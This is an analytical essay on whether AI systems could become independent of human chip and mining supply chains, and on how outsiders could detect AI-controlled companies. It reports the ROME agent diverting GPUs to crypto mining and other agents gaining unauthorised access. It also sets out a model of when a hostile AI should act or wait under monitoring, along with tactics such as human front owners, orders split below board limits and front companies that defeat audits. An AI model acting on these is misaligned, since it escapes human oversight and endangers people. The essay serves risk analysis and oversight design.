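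On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment to race to automate as soon as AI can do their work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, because they will already have automated much of their work with earlier AI systems and could install the latest ones quickly. A couple of years seems short, given that a leading-edge fab takes three to five years to build.

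In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by how far output would fall if people stopped working. In farming, the drop has always been 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters need people to run them. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can first produce anything without people. They reach "parity" when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would. They reach "supremacy" when output would rise without people, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer.

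Bare adequacy would not sustain an AI population, because hardware wears out. Suppose that each year the chip industry makes half as many GPUs as are already in use, and that a fifth of those in use fail. If removing people cut output by 60%, the industry would make just enough GPUs to replace the failed ones. If it cut output by 90%, the industry would still have reached adequacy, but it would replace only a quarter of the failed GPUs, and the AI population would shrink.

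Cotra thinks AI research could reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the supply chain would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate was 50 years.

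Lee bases his forecast largely on his reporting about robots that spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks they needed no major breakthrough to spread, and suspects that thin profits and the need for repairs and human help held them back.

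Self-driving cars followed a similar course. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that electric driverless taxis now operate commercially in more than 20 cities, while cars that can drive themselves anywhere are not expected soon. This supports Lee's view that the last improvements take a long time. The taxis also show that a company can use a limited machine where conditions suit it, and mines and fabs are more controlled than city streets.

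Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful without new hardware. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. He points out that a robot can dance but struggles to pick something up without crushing it, because that takes exactly the right amount of force.

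The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the data to train a robot's touch because they don't even have the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for imperfect cameras. Cotra did not know whether engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million. Lee accepted that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

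He was more worried about repairs. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost $1 million, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Suppose each robot fails after a week of running, and a repair takes 40 hours of robot labour, including the time to make the spare part. Repairs would then take up about a quarter of all robot labour. If each repair took more than 168 hours, or a full week, the robots could not keep up even if they did nothing else.

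Lee thinks an AI that needed only a thousand robots could manage with machines that broke down every week. It could repair them for years from a warehouse of spare parts, but a fleet of millions would need factories to make the parts.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to assume that robot production would double each year once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. She put current production at around 10,000 a year. If that doubled annually, manufacturers would have built about 10 million robots after ten years, 100 million after a little more than 13 and a billion in less than 17. Lee estimates that getting from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion practical robots would take 10 to 20 years. They therefore roughly agree about the pace of production, but disagree about whether robots good enough to begin this scale-up already exist and how many an AI population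 would need.

### Unwritten knowledge and the last 1% of the work

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run the machines. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their equipment and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

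Cotra gave two answers. Companies could train AI systems on these tasks before the workers disappeared, because automating the tasks would be profitable. AI systems might also learn well enough that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Experience in the industry gives some reason to doubt the second answer. dnhkng points out that Samsung has been trying and failing since 2018 or 2019 to match the share of TSMC's chips that work, despite a comparable research budget. TSMC also gives engineers for its Arizona fab 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan, even though their teachers want them to learn. An AI system might learn faster from each experiment than an engineer does, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to go through the fab.

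The first answer depends on how much companies would gain from automating fab work. Lee asked whether a fab without people would make chips much faster or only save on wages. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more fabs. TSMC can't expand quickly enough to meet demand, and Collier pointed out that American fabs have trouble finding trained staff. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. He thought most routine fab work was probably automated already, leaving people to fix the machines.

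Collier then pointed out that a chip supply chain uses thousands of other products, and that their makers may have less reason to automate. Cotra expects robots with general skills to take on many of these jobs at once, just as language models learned to write both code and essays from the same broad training. Lee expects companies to keep using specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest. A robot fixed to a factory floor is cheaper and sturdier than one that walks, but someone has to bring it the parts.

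This last 1% of the work could take more than 1% of the people. Suppose a supply chain has 10,000 mines, factories and depots with 100 workers each, a million people in all. If machines did 99% of the work, 10,000 people could in theory do the rest. But Lee points out that if a mine in Chile sometimes needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. If every site needed someone present at all times, and covering a full week took five employees, the supply chain would need 50,000 people.

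Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Nobody has worked out the number properly, and Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. The table starts from an assumed 30 million people.

| Share of the remaining human work that machines take over | People still required |
|---|---|
| None | 30 million |
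| 90% | 3 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

These figures assume the AI population stays the same size. If machines took over 99% of the work while the supply chain grew a hundredfold, it would still need 30 million people. Lee expects companies to expand in roughly this way, so extensive automation might not reduce the number of people AI depends on.

Cotra wants to know how many people the supply chain would need because, if it needed only thousands or hundreds, AI systems could run it with a small group of people they had coerced or who had chosen to help. She also describes a stage at which the remaining workers would need no special knowledge, because AI systems could watch through head-mounted cameras and tell them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but only with tens of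 millions of workers, and he doubts they would put up with it.

### Trucks, fabs and robots in late 2026

Autonomous haul trucks are the clearest example of automation in mining, the start of the supply chain. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 of them at the world's surface mines in July 2026. GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025) gives 3,832 for a year earlier, so the fleet grew by 48%. Both totals include trucks equipped to drive themselves that may still have a driver.

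Almost all of this growth was in China, where the number rose from 2,090 to 3,843. In the rest of the world, it rose about 6%, from 1,742 to 1,841. Many of the trucks work in coal and iron-ore mines. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports that the largest fleet in a November 2025 count, 420 trucks, was at a Chinese coal mine. It also reports that self-driving, ready-to-convert and remote-controlled machines together made up 4.2% of the main types of mobile mining equipment, up from less than 1% in 2020.

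Individual mines have gone much further. At the Roy Hill iron-ore mine in Australia, 78 trucks converted to run without drivers took more than three years to move their first 100 million tonnes and five months to move the most recent 100 million, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*. Pitts (2026), writing for the mining publication Skillings, reports a claim by the Chinese company CiDi that one person can supervise about 100 of its trucks at some sites, but warns that this ratio depends on the mine's layout, its traffic and how often something unexpected happens. Mines still need people to maintain equipment, run the control room and look after the network. At the Salobo copper complex in Brazil, 19 trucks are driverless and others still have drivers.

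Copper mining may become more automated as companies open new sites. The company reopening the Viscaria mine in Sweden plans to restart production in 2028 and has designed the tunnels and working areas around machines that operators will supervise from the surface.

A labour dispute at Samsung showed how much chipmaking still depends on people. In April 2026, members of the company's main union voted by more than 90% to strike. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026), a French news report, reports that output fell by more than half on the lines that make chips for other companies and by 18% on the more automated memory lines. This resembles the removal of people that Cotra asks about, but only for a short time and at one company. Suppliers whose workers were not on strike kept providing electricity, chemicals and spare parts.

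Samsung then continued with its plan to run fabs without production staff by 2030. It gave more than 60 equipment suppliers access to a system for sharing machine data, so that they can diagnose faults without sending a technician. Samsung says it has cut production staff by about 85% and breakdowns by nearly 90% on the packaging lines it has already converted. These lines are a small part of its operations, and packaging is a different job from making the chips on a wafer. Clubic reports that TSMC, SK Hynix and Intel are also aiming for autonomous fabs by about 2030.

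People still do most of the work of repairing the machines, and a fab that repairs itself is some way off. Samsung has formed a team to develop robots for its fabs, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects them to start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. In November, Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reported that the three memory makers were still working on common charging standards for mobile robots.

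Samsung's plans go further than its current equipment. 아시아경제's *삼성, 휴머노이드 투입한 '자율형 팹' 선언* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, describes a video Samsung showed in March. In it, a mobile robot carries a part to a faulty machine, and a humanoid robot takes the part and inspects the machine. Samsung says its approach can cut the time needed to restore production to about a third. Soha's *Samsung hướng tới nhà máy AI toàn cầu vào năm 2030* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, cautions that the company has so far presented a roadmap, not a finished system. Soha thinks a two-armed robot on wheels is the most likely to appear in the factories, which fits Lee's expectation that companies will choose simpler machines over ones that walk.

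Chip design should be easier to automate than repair, because designers already work on computers. Cotra guesses that chip designers use AI tools wherever they can. Better designs could get more computing from each wafer, but the chips still have to be made. Google, for example, designs its own AI processors, but Cotra notes that TSMC remains the bottleneck in manufacturing.

Some company leaders want to join all these steps. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. The robots would then run the whole supply chain, from digging up and refining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, building the first million would take almost seven years.

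People are asking for all of this expansion. Mining companies want cheaper haulage, Samsung wants fabs that stop less often, and Altman wants more computing power. But the finished equipment would work equally well for an AI system that took control of it, and there would be fewer workers who could refuse its orders.

### Whether an AI would harm the people it needs

If an AI killed the people who run power plants and make GPUs, its own hardware would eventually fail. AI Impacts therefore argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI in a world like today's. A very intelligent AI might believe it could rebuild the supply chain by itself, but it would be risking its survival on skills it had never tested.

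An AI would find it hard to hide tests of its ability to run a supply chain. AI Impacts points out that people could detect an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. An unrequested chip factory would therefore serve as a warning. That warning would be less reliable if companies were already asking AI systems to run fabs and power plants, because the systems could then practise openly.

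The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI without that concern might not mind losing its chip supply, but AI Impacts notes that it would also have less reason to gather resources or kill anyone. Some people kill others and then themselves, so an AI might do something similar, but that is a different danger from an AI seeking lasting power.

The dnhkng blog makes the strongest claim about how long the dependence will last, arguing that even a superintelligent AI would need human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years. It argues that seizing their fabs would not help, because engineers could withhold what they know, and watching them work would not reveal how they sense that a batch of wafers is going wrong. The AI would also need the wider economy, because a company that makes chemicals for fabs may need sales to carmakers and medical firms to stay in business.

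An AI might be able to survive for years without making any chips. Suppose everyone died, leaving one AI that was as capable as a first-rate engineer and had a chip connected to a solar panel and two robots it could control remotely. It could collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, run another copy of itself on each set, and build more robots from salvaged parts. The power grid might fail within days, so the AI would have to rewire solar panels that normally shut down when the grid does. The panels could last for about 30 years.

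If a tenth of the salvaged GPUs failed each year, an AI that started with a million would have about 350,000 after ten years and 120,000 after 20. It might still have plenty of computing power at the end of the period in dnhkng's estimate. It could also try to make chips in ways that companies find too expensive. Electron beams, for example, can draw very fine patterns on a wafer with equipment that is much simpler than an EUV machine but far slower. An AI with no customers could fill huge warehouses with this equipment and accept slow production.

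This plan depends on robots that can repair one another, find their way through abandoned cities and eventually build a chip industry. Today's robots can't do this, and two robots trying to repair each other might break down before completing one repair. Scavenging is therefore a much weaker objection while robots remain as limited as Lee describes. Better robots would make the objection more serious, even if AI systems could not yet run a fab.

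An AI could also keep some people alive to work for it. AI Impacts replies that it would have to persuade or coerce skilled workers across the world, which would be much harder than controlling a small group in one place. This objection is good if the supply chain needs tens of millions of people. If it needed only 3,000, an AI could find enough volunteers even if only one person in a million was willing, or about 8,000 people worldwide. These volunteers would still need the right skills or the ability to follow instructions.

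Dependence on people gives an AI a reason to delay killing them, but not to give up that goal. A RAND researcher writing in Scientific American names four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective, control over weapons or other dangerous systems, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that an AI could take control first and wait as long as it liked before killing people. It also points out that conquerors do not have to kill most of a population, giving the example of the Netherlands, where about 1,150 deaths in a country of 9 million were enough to end resistance. An AI in control could make people build the robots that would replace them.

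Whether an AI that is not yet in control would wait depends on its chances of surviving until it no longer needs people. Let p be the chance that it could rebuild the supply chain if it acted now, and q the chance if it waited W years for better robots. Let r be the chance each year that people switch it off first. Waiting is the better plan if

q × (1 − r)^W > p

Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile AI has a 20% chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 90% chance if it waits ten years without being stopped. If the chance of being stopped is 10% a year, waiting succeeds about 31% of the time, so the AI waits. If it is 20% a year, waiting succeeds less than 10% of the time, and the AI does better to act at once. Close monitoring could therefore make a hostile AI act sooner, although it should also make an early attempt more likely to fail.

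Even while an AI depends on people, that dependence protects them only against harm that would deprive it of their work. The computer scientist David Duvenaud summed up a similar argument about states for 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." An AI that needed lithography engineers would have a reason to keep them, and the people who feed and house them, safe and willing to work, but much less reason to spare a farmer whose crops none of them ate.

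## 2026: what AI systems have acquired unasked, and what stands between them and a factory

AI systems still depend on people to make their chips, but at least one appears to have taken computing power that nobody gave it. That system, ROME, is an AI agent, meaning a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the case and how the team trained ROME.

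### GPUs that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to The Block's news report *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. ROME completed just under 25% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The team trained it on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks such as repairing software. Agents made these attempts in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments with restricted network access.

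Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code, and that the agent had started those actions.

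According to the team, the agent diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining, and in one case connected to an outside computer without permission. Nobody had prompted it to do either, and its tasks required neither. The researchers found out through a separate security system that monitored the network, because their training metrics had not alerted them.

The report leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the case. It includes no logs, no count of the episodes or the GPUs involved, and no information on how much money was earned or who would have received it. It is also unclear which model did the mining. The team blames reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, which suggests that ROME did it. But they describe the incident in a section on collecting examples for ROME to learn from, and other models, including Anthropic's Claude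 and a larger Alibaba model, produced some of those examples. When Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wider attention in March, neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately commented.

### Why an agent might have mined

The researchers call the events "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during this kind of training. They do not explain what goal the mining served. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the mining to the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar resources, though it describes the mining only as an attempt.

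Mining cryptocurrency would have been a poor way to help with a short task. In this type of training, a round of attempts can last a few hundred seconds. If a GPU could earn $1 a day, an agent that controlled 100 of them for ten minutes would earn about 70 cents, and the team describes no way for it to spend the money. If the task needed more computing, it would have been better to use the GPUs directly.

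Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that mining helped the agent earn a high reward, but the team presents no evidence of this. Live Science also suggests that the training data may have contained examples of automated mining, in which case the agent could have reproduced a familiar sequence of commands in the wrong place.

A post on X by an account called FutureLab2025, which some readers took to be speaking for Alibaba, offers another explanation. According to the post, a model was investigating unusual processor use on a server for a security audit, and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The post also claims that everything happened inside an isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it. This is hard to reconcile with the team's report, in which the activity went beyond the sandbox and took GPUs away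 from training. If the post is accurate, the agent did something strange during its task but was not gathering resources.

Detailed logs could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the logs would probably show |
|---|---|
| The agent mined as a means to finish its task | It spent the money on something the task needed, or tried to |
| It repeated a pattern from its training data | Commands that resemble training examples, even where money could not help |
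| It staged a scenario for a security audit | A task about suspicious processes, and perhaps a miner that earned nothing |
| Someone else's instructions misled it | Text or code from an outsider, shortly before the mining began |

The team's finding that the agent started the actions does not rule out that it was obeying a hidden instruction, because the logs would also show the agent starting them in that case. The researchers know about this danger, and they later planted malicious instructions in code and tool descriptions to create training examples, which they paired with examples of safe behaviour.

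ROME is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent can use computing power for something nobody requested, but weak evidence that it had a goal of acquiring resources. An agent that looked for other GPUs after losing the first ones would be stronger evidence of such a goal. The team reports that the violations recurred, but not whether the agent was pursuing the same goal each time.

### Experiments on resource-seeking

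In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, many of them yes-or-no. Larger models expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to keep their goals from changing. But a model may say it wants resources because its training text contains many stories about power-hungry machines, and may never take resources when it has the chance.

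In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, Pan, Chan, Zou and colleagues (2023) put agents into 134 text-based adventure games with more than half a million scenes, and measured how often the agents chose to seek power, harm others or break ethical rules. They found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically, and could reduce it by steering the agents. But money and influence often help a player win such games, so an agent that collects them may have learned only how the game works.

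Both studies predate agents like ROME, which can act on real computers. A closer test would give such an agent the same task many times and vary only whether extra GPUs would help. If it took spare GPUs in 40 of 200 runs when they would speed up the work, but in 4 of 200 when they would not, it would seem to be taking them as a means to finish the task. If it took them in 20 of 200 runs either way, a habit from training would be the better explanation.

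Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If an agent misused GPUs in one attempt out of 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A million attempts, roughly the number in ROME's training set, would produce about 100 cases. A company could therefore test an agent several thousand times, see nothing wrong and still encounter the problem after deploying it.

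### Erratic behaviour and lasting goals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents in the largest incident were mainly trying to work out how a test was scored.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, rejects the idea that such systems have agendas of their own. In these agents, a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and feeds back the result. Newport argues that language models produce plausible text, which isn't necessarily text that respects what people want, and that later training corrects this only crudely. The same flaw that makes a chatbot invent a quotation may lead an agent with powerful tools to break into a computer. He points out that Cicero, Meta's AI system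 for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, plans differently and has never tried to get onto the internet.

If Newport is right, similar agents could waste a great deal of computing power but would struggle to build an industry. Building a fab takes years of purchases that all serve the same plan. If an agent had a 1% chance of straying from the plan at each step and never returned to it, its chance of completing 1,000 steps would be about one in 23,000.

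However, the program that runs the agent includes the history of the work in each new request, so a strange plan could persist once it entered that record. Reinforcement learning also rewards agents for succeeding, which makes their behaviour less like a series of plausible guesses. OpenAI described its models in the July incident as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark, according to an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. This focus, like o1-preview's persistence in its security test, served a goal that people had set, but a persistent agent could still go further than people intended if its task were badly defined.

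All the publicly known cases involve computing power, access to computers or money, and none involves a mine or a factory. Axios mentions one involving money, in which an agent decided without prompting to look for a job.

### Money, machines and people who can refuse

To get from a few diverted GPUs to a chip factory, an AI system would need money, a legal owner for the property, contracts, permits, specialised machines and workers. Money is the most obvious gap. Suppose again that a GPU earns $1 a day by mining. An AI that secretly controlled 10,000 GPUs would earn $3.65 million a year and would need more than 8,000 years to afford a $30 billion factory. With a million GPUs it would still need 82 years, and the owners would surely notice a million missing GPUs.

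An AI would therefore need either a profitable business or control of someone else's budget. Making payments is becoming easier. Currency News' *AI spending money* describes x402, a system launched by Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets an agent pay for an online service from a cryptocurrency wallet without a person confirming the payment. It has handled more than 100 million transactions. The article's suggestion that ROME was trying to create this kind of access for itself is a guess. A system for buying data or computing time does little to help an AI get a copper lease, since the seller would want to know who was taking on the obligations that came with the land.

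An AI with enough money and a company to hold the property could buy most of the other things a factory needs. It could hire an engineering firm to design the plant, lawyers to apply for permits and contractors to find workers, none of which requires robots. AI systems have already planned and hosted live events, so they can at least arrange for people to turn up at a place and do something.

Each purchase, however, involves people who might ask questions. A permit application names an applicant and a site, and neighbours can object. Banks have to verify their customers. ASML makes so few EUV machines that an order from an unknown company would stand out. Paying an established chipmaker to expand would attract less attention, and the AI would then need a convincing company more than engineering skill.

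### A company that AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for such a company. The paper illustrates the problem this is meant to solve with an example set in 2030. A user accepts an offer to make their home internet connection faster, and the AI system creates 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies. Three months later, the police arrive because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the change. Investigators could face the same difficulty if an AI leased a copper deposit while carrying out an instruction to cut costs.

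Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise no sale or loan without it. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AI systems. Authorities could therefore trace any action to the company and then to an identifiable person. Arbel and colleagues think too few people would adopt this form voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

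They also expect A-corps to develop stable goals. An AI manager that shared control with systems that had different goals might lose the company's money and computing power, and badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt. The survivors would mostly pursue the goals of their senior AI managers. The law could influence these companies through fines, licences and confiscation, because losing resources would make their goals harder to achieve.

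This would make it easier to find out who owns an unrequested mine, but it would not ensure that the owner wanted the mine. The companies that survived would be good at keeping resources and acting on their managers' goals, which is close to what makes an expansion dangerous. Fines also work only within limits. If a company gains b by breaking a rule, has a chance p of getting caught and then pays F, the fine deters it only when

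p × F > b

If an A-corp could gain $10 million by opening a mine without a water permit and had a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter it. A company with only $30 million in assets would have an expected loss of at most $6 million, so it would still expect to profit from breaking the rule. Courts could pursue the owner for the rest of the fine, but Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Regulators could instead require insurance before the mine opened.

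### Ownership without a new law

An AI may not need an A-corp to control property. Delaware, where many US companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but its rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser. The legal paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) describes how a person could form an LLC, sign an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. The program would control the company's bank account and land in practice, although the law would not recognise the program as a person.

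This might not work. Some state laws dissolve an LLC that goes without members for a set period, and courts might refuse to let a private agreement override them. A bank or mine inspector could also refuse to deal with a company that had no person responsible for it. It would be much simpler for an AI to rely on a human owner who signs whatever it recommends. A board that has given up oversight to keep pace with competitors might fill that role without the AI deceiving anyone.

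Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also prohibit them from owning property or serving as company directors, officers or managers. By contrast, the European Parliament suggested in 2017 a category of "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage.

A ban on AI personhood stops an AI from owning a mine in its own name and would probably make courts more hostile to an LLC without members. It does little to stop an AI from controlling a company whose human owner and director both follow its advice. The Ohio bill would make it illegal to appoint the AI as manager, but the AI could make the same decisions as an adviser. To prevent that, the law would have to require people to use their own judgement, which is much harder to enforce than a rule about who can be registered as an owner or manager.

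### What an outsider could check

An investigation into whose interests a new mine or fab serves could start with its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. US law requires some companies to report them, although in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States. Ownership shares can be misleading when companies own other companies. Suppose a person owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a second company, which owns 60% of a mine. The person can outvote everyone else at each level but has a claim to only about 22% of the mine's profits. Disclosure rules usually ask about control as well as ownership, because an inspector who looked only for people with a claim to at least a quarter of the profits would miss the person who controls the mine.

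A human front defeats this check more completely. The register would show a real person with a majority stake, and every document could be accurate. But the register does not record whether the owner has ever overruled the AI, which is what matters. An inspector could ask the owner why the company chose this deposit and request an example of a proposal they had rejected. A front could prepare answers, but would find it harder to produce years of correspondence that includes rejected proposals.

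A second check is who approved the investment. Board minutes and signed orders may show that a named person agreed to build a fab, but how long that person spent on the decision also matters. If a director signs 10,000 orders in an eight-hour day, each gets less than three seconds. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes an economics paper in which the scarce resource in an economy full of agents is "human verification bandwidth", or people's capacity to check what agents have done.

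Delegation can hide the decision to build a fab. A board might review every purchase above $1 million and leave smaller ones to an AI system. The system could then split a $30 billion project into 30,001 orders, each just under the limit, and the directors would never see a proposal for the fab. Auditors could add up related orders, but the system might spread them over several subsidiaries with different boards. Inspectors would then have to start at the building site and trace who paid each contractor.

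The buyers of the output are a third source of evidence, but the first buyer can give the wrong impression. Suppose a chipmaker sells 30% of its chips to makers of phones and hospital equipment for people, and 70% to a data-centre company. The data-centre company devotes 20% of its computing to people, 50% to work for the chipmaker and 30% to projects that AI systems run for their own ends. If c is the share of the chips' value that eventually serves people, and d is the same share for the computing, then

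c = 0.3 + 0.7d

d = 0.2 + 0.5c

Solving these gives a c of about 68%, more than twice the share that goes directly to people. The calculation partly counts the computing that returns to the chipmaker, because that computing helps make more chips for phones and hospitals.

Suppose the makers of phones and hospital equipment are really front companies that pass all their chips to the AI systems' own projects. The 0.3 in the first equation becomes zero, and c falls to about 22%. The chipmaker's accounts would look the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to trace the chips to the buildings where they run. An auditor could find large data centres by their electricity use, but tracing the chips would be much harder if the front companies scattered them over many sites.

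The remaining check is to measure what share of the income reaches people as wages, taxes, dividends or cheaper goods. A low share in one year proves little, because companies that people own also reinvest heavily when they are growing. It would be more worrying if the share stayed near zero for a decade while the company kept building and its owners could not explain why.

Front companies can inflate this figure too. Suppose a mine pays $100 million in dividends to a holding company with human owners, and the holding company lends $90 million back to the mine. The accounts show $100 million paid to the owners, but people can have received at most $10 million. An auditor who can see both transactions can correct the figure by subtracting the loan. If the money returns through three more companies in countries that keep such records secret, the auditor may never see the loan and would then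 count the full $100 million as paid to the owners.
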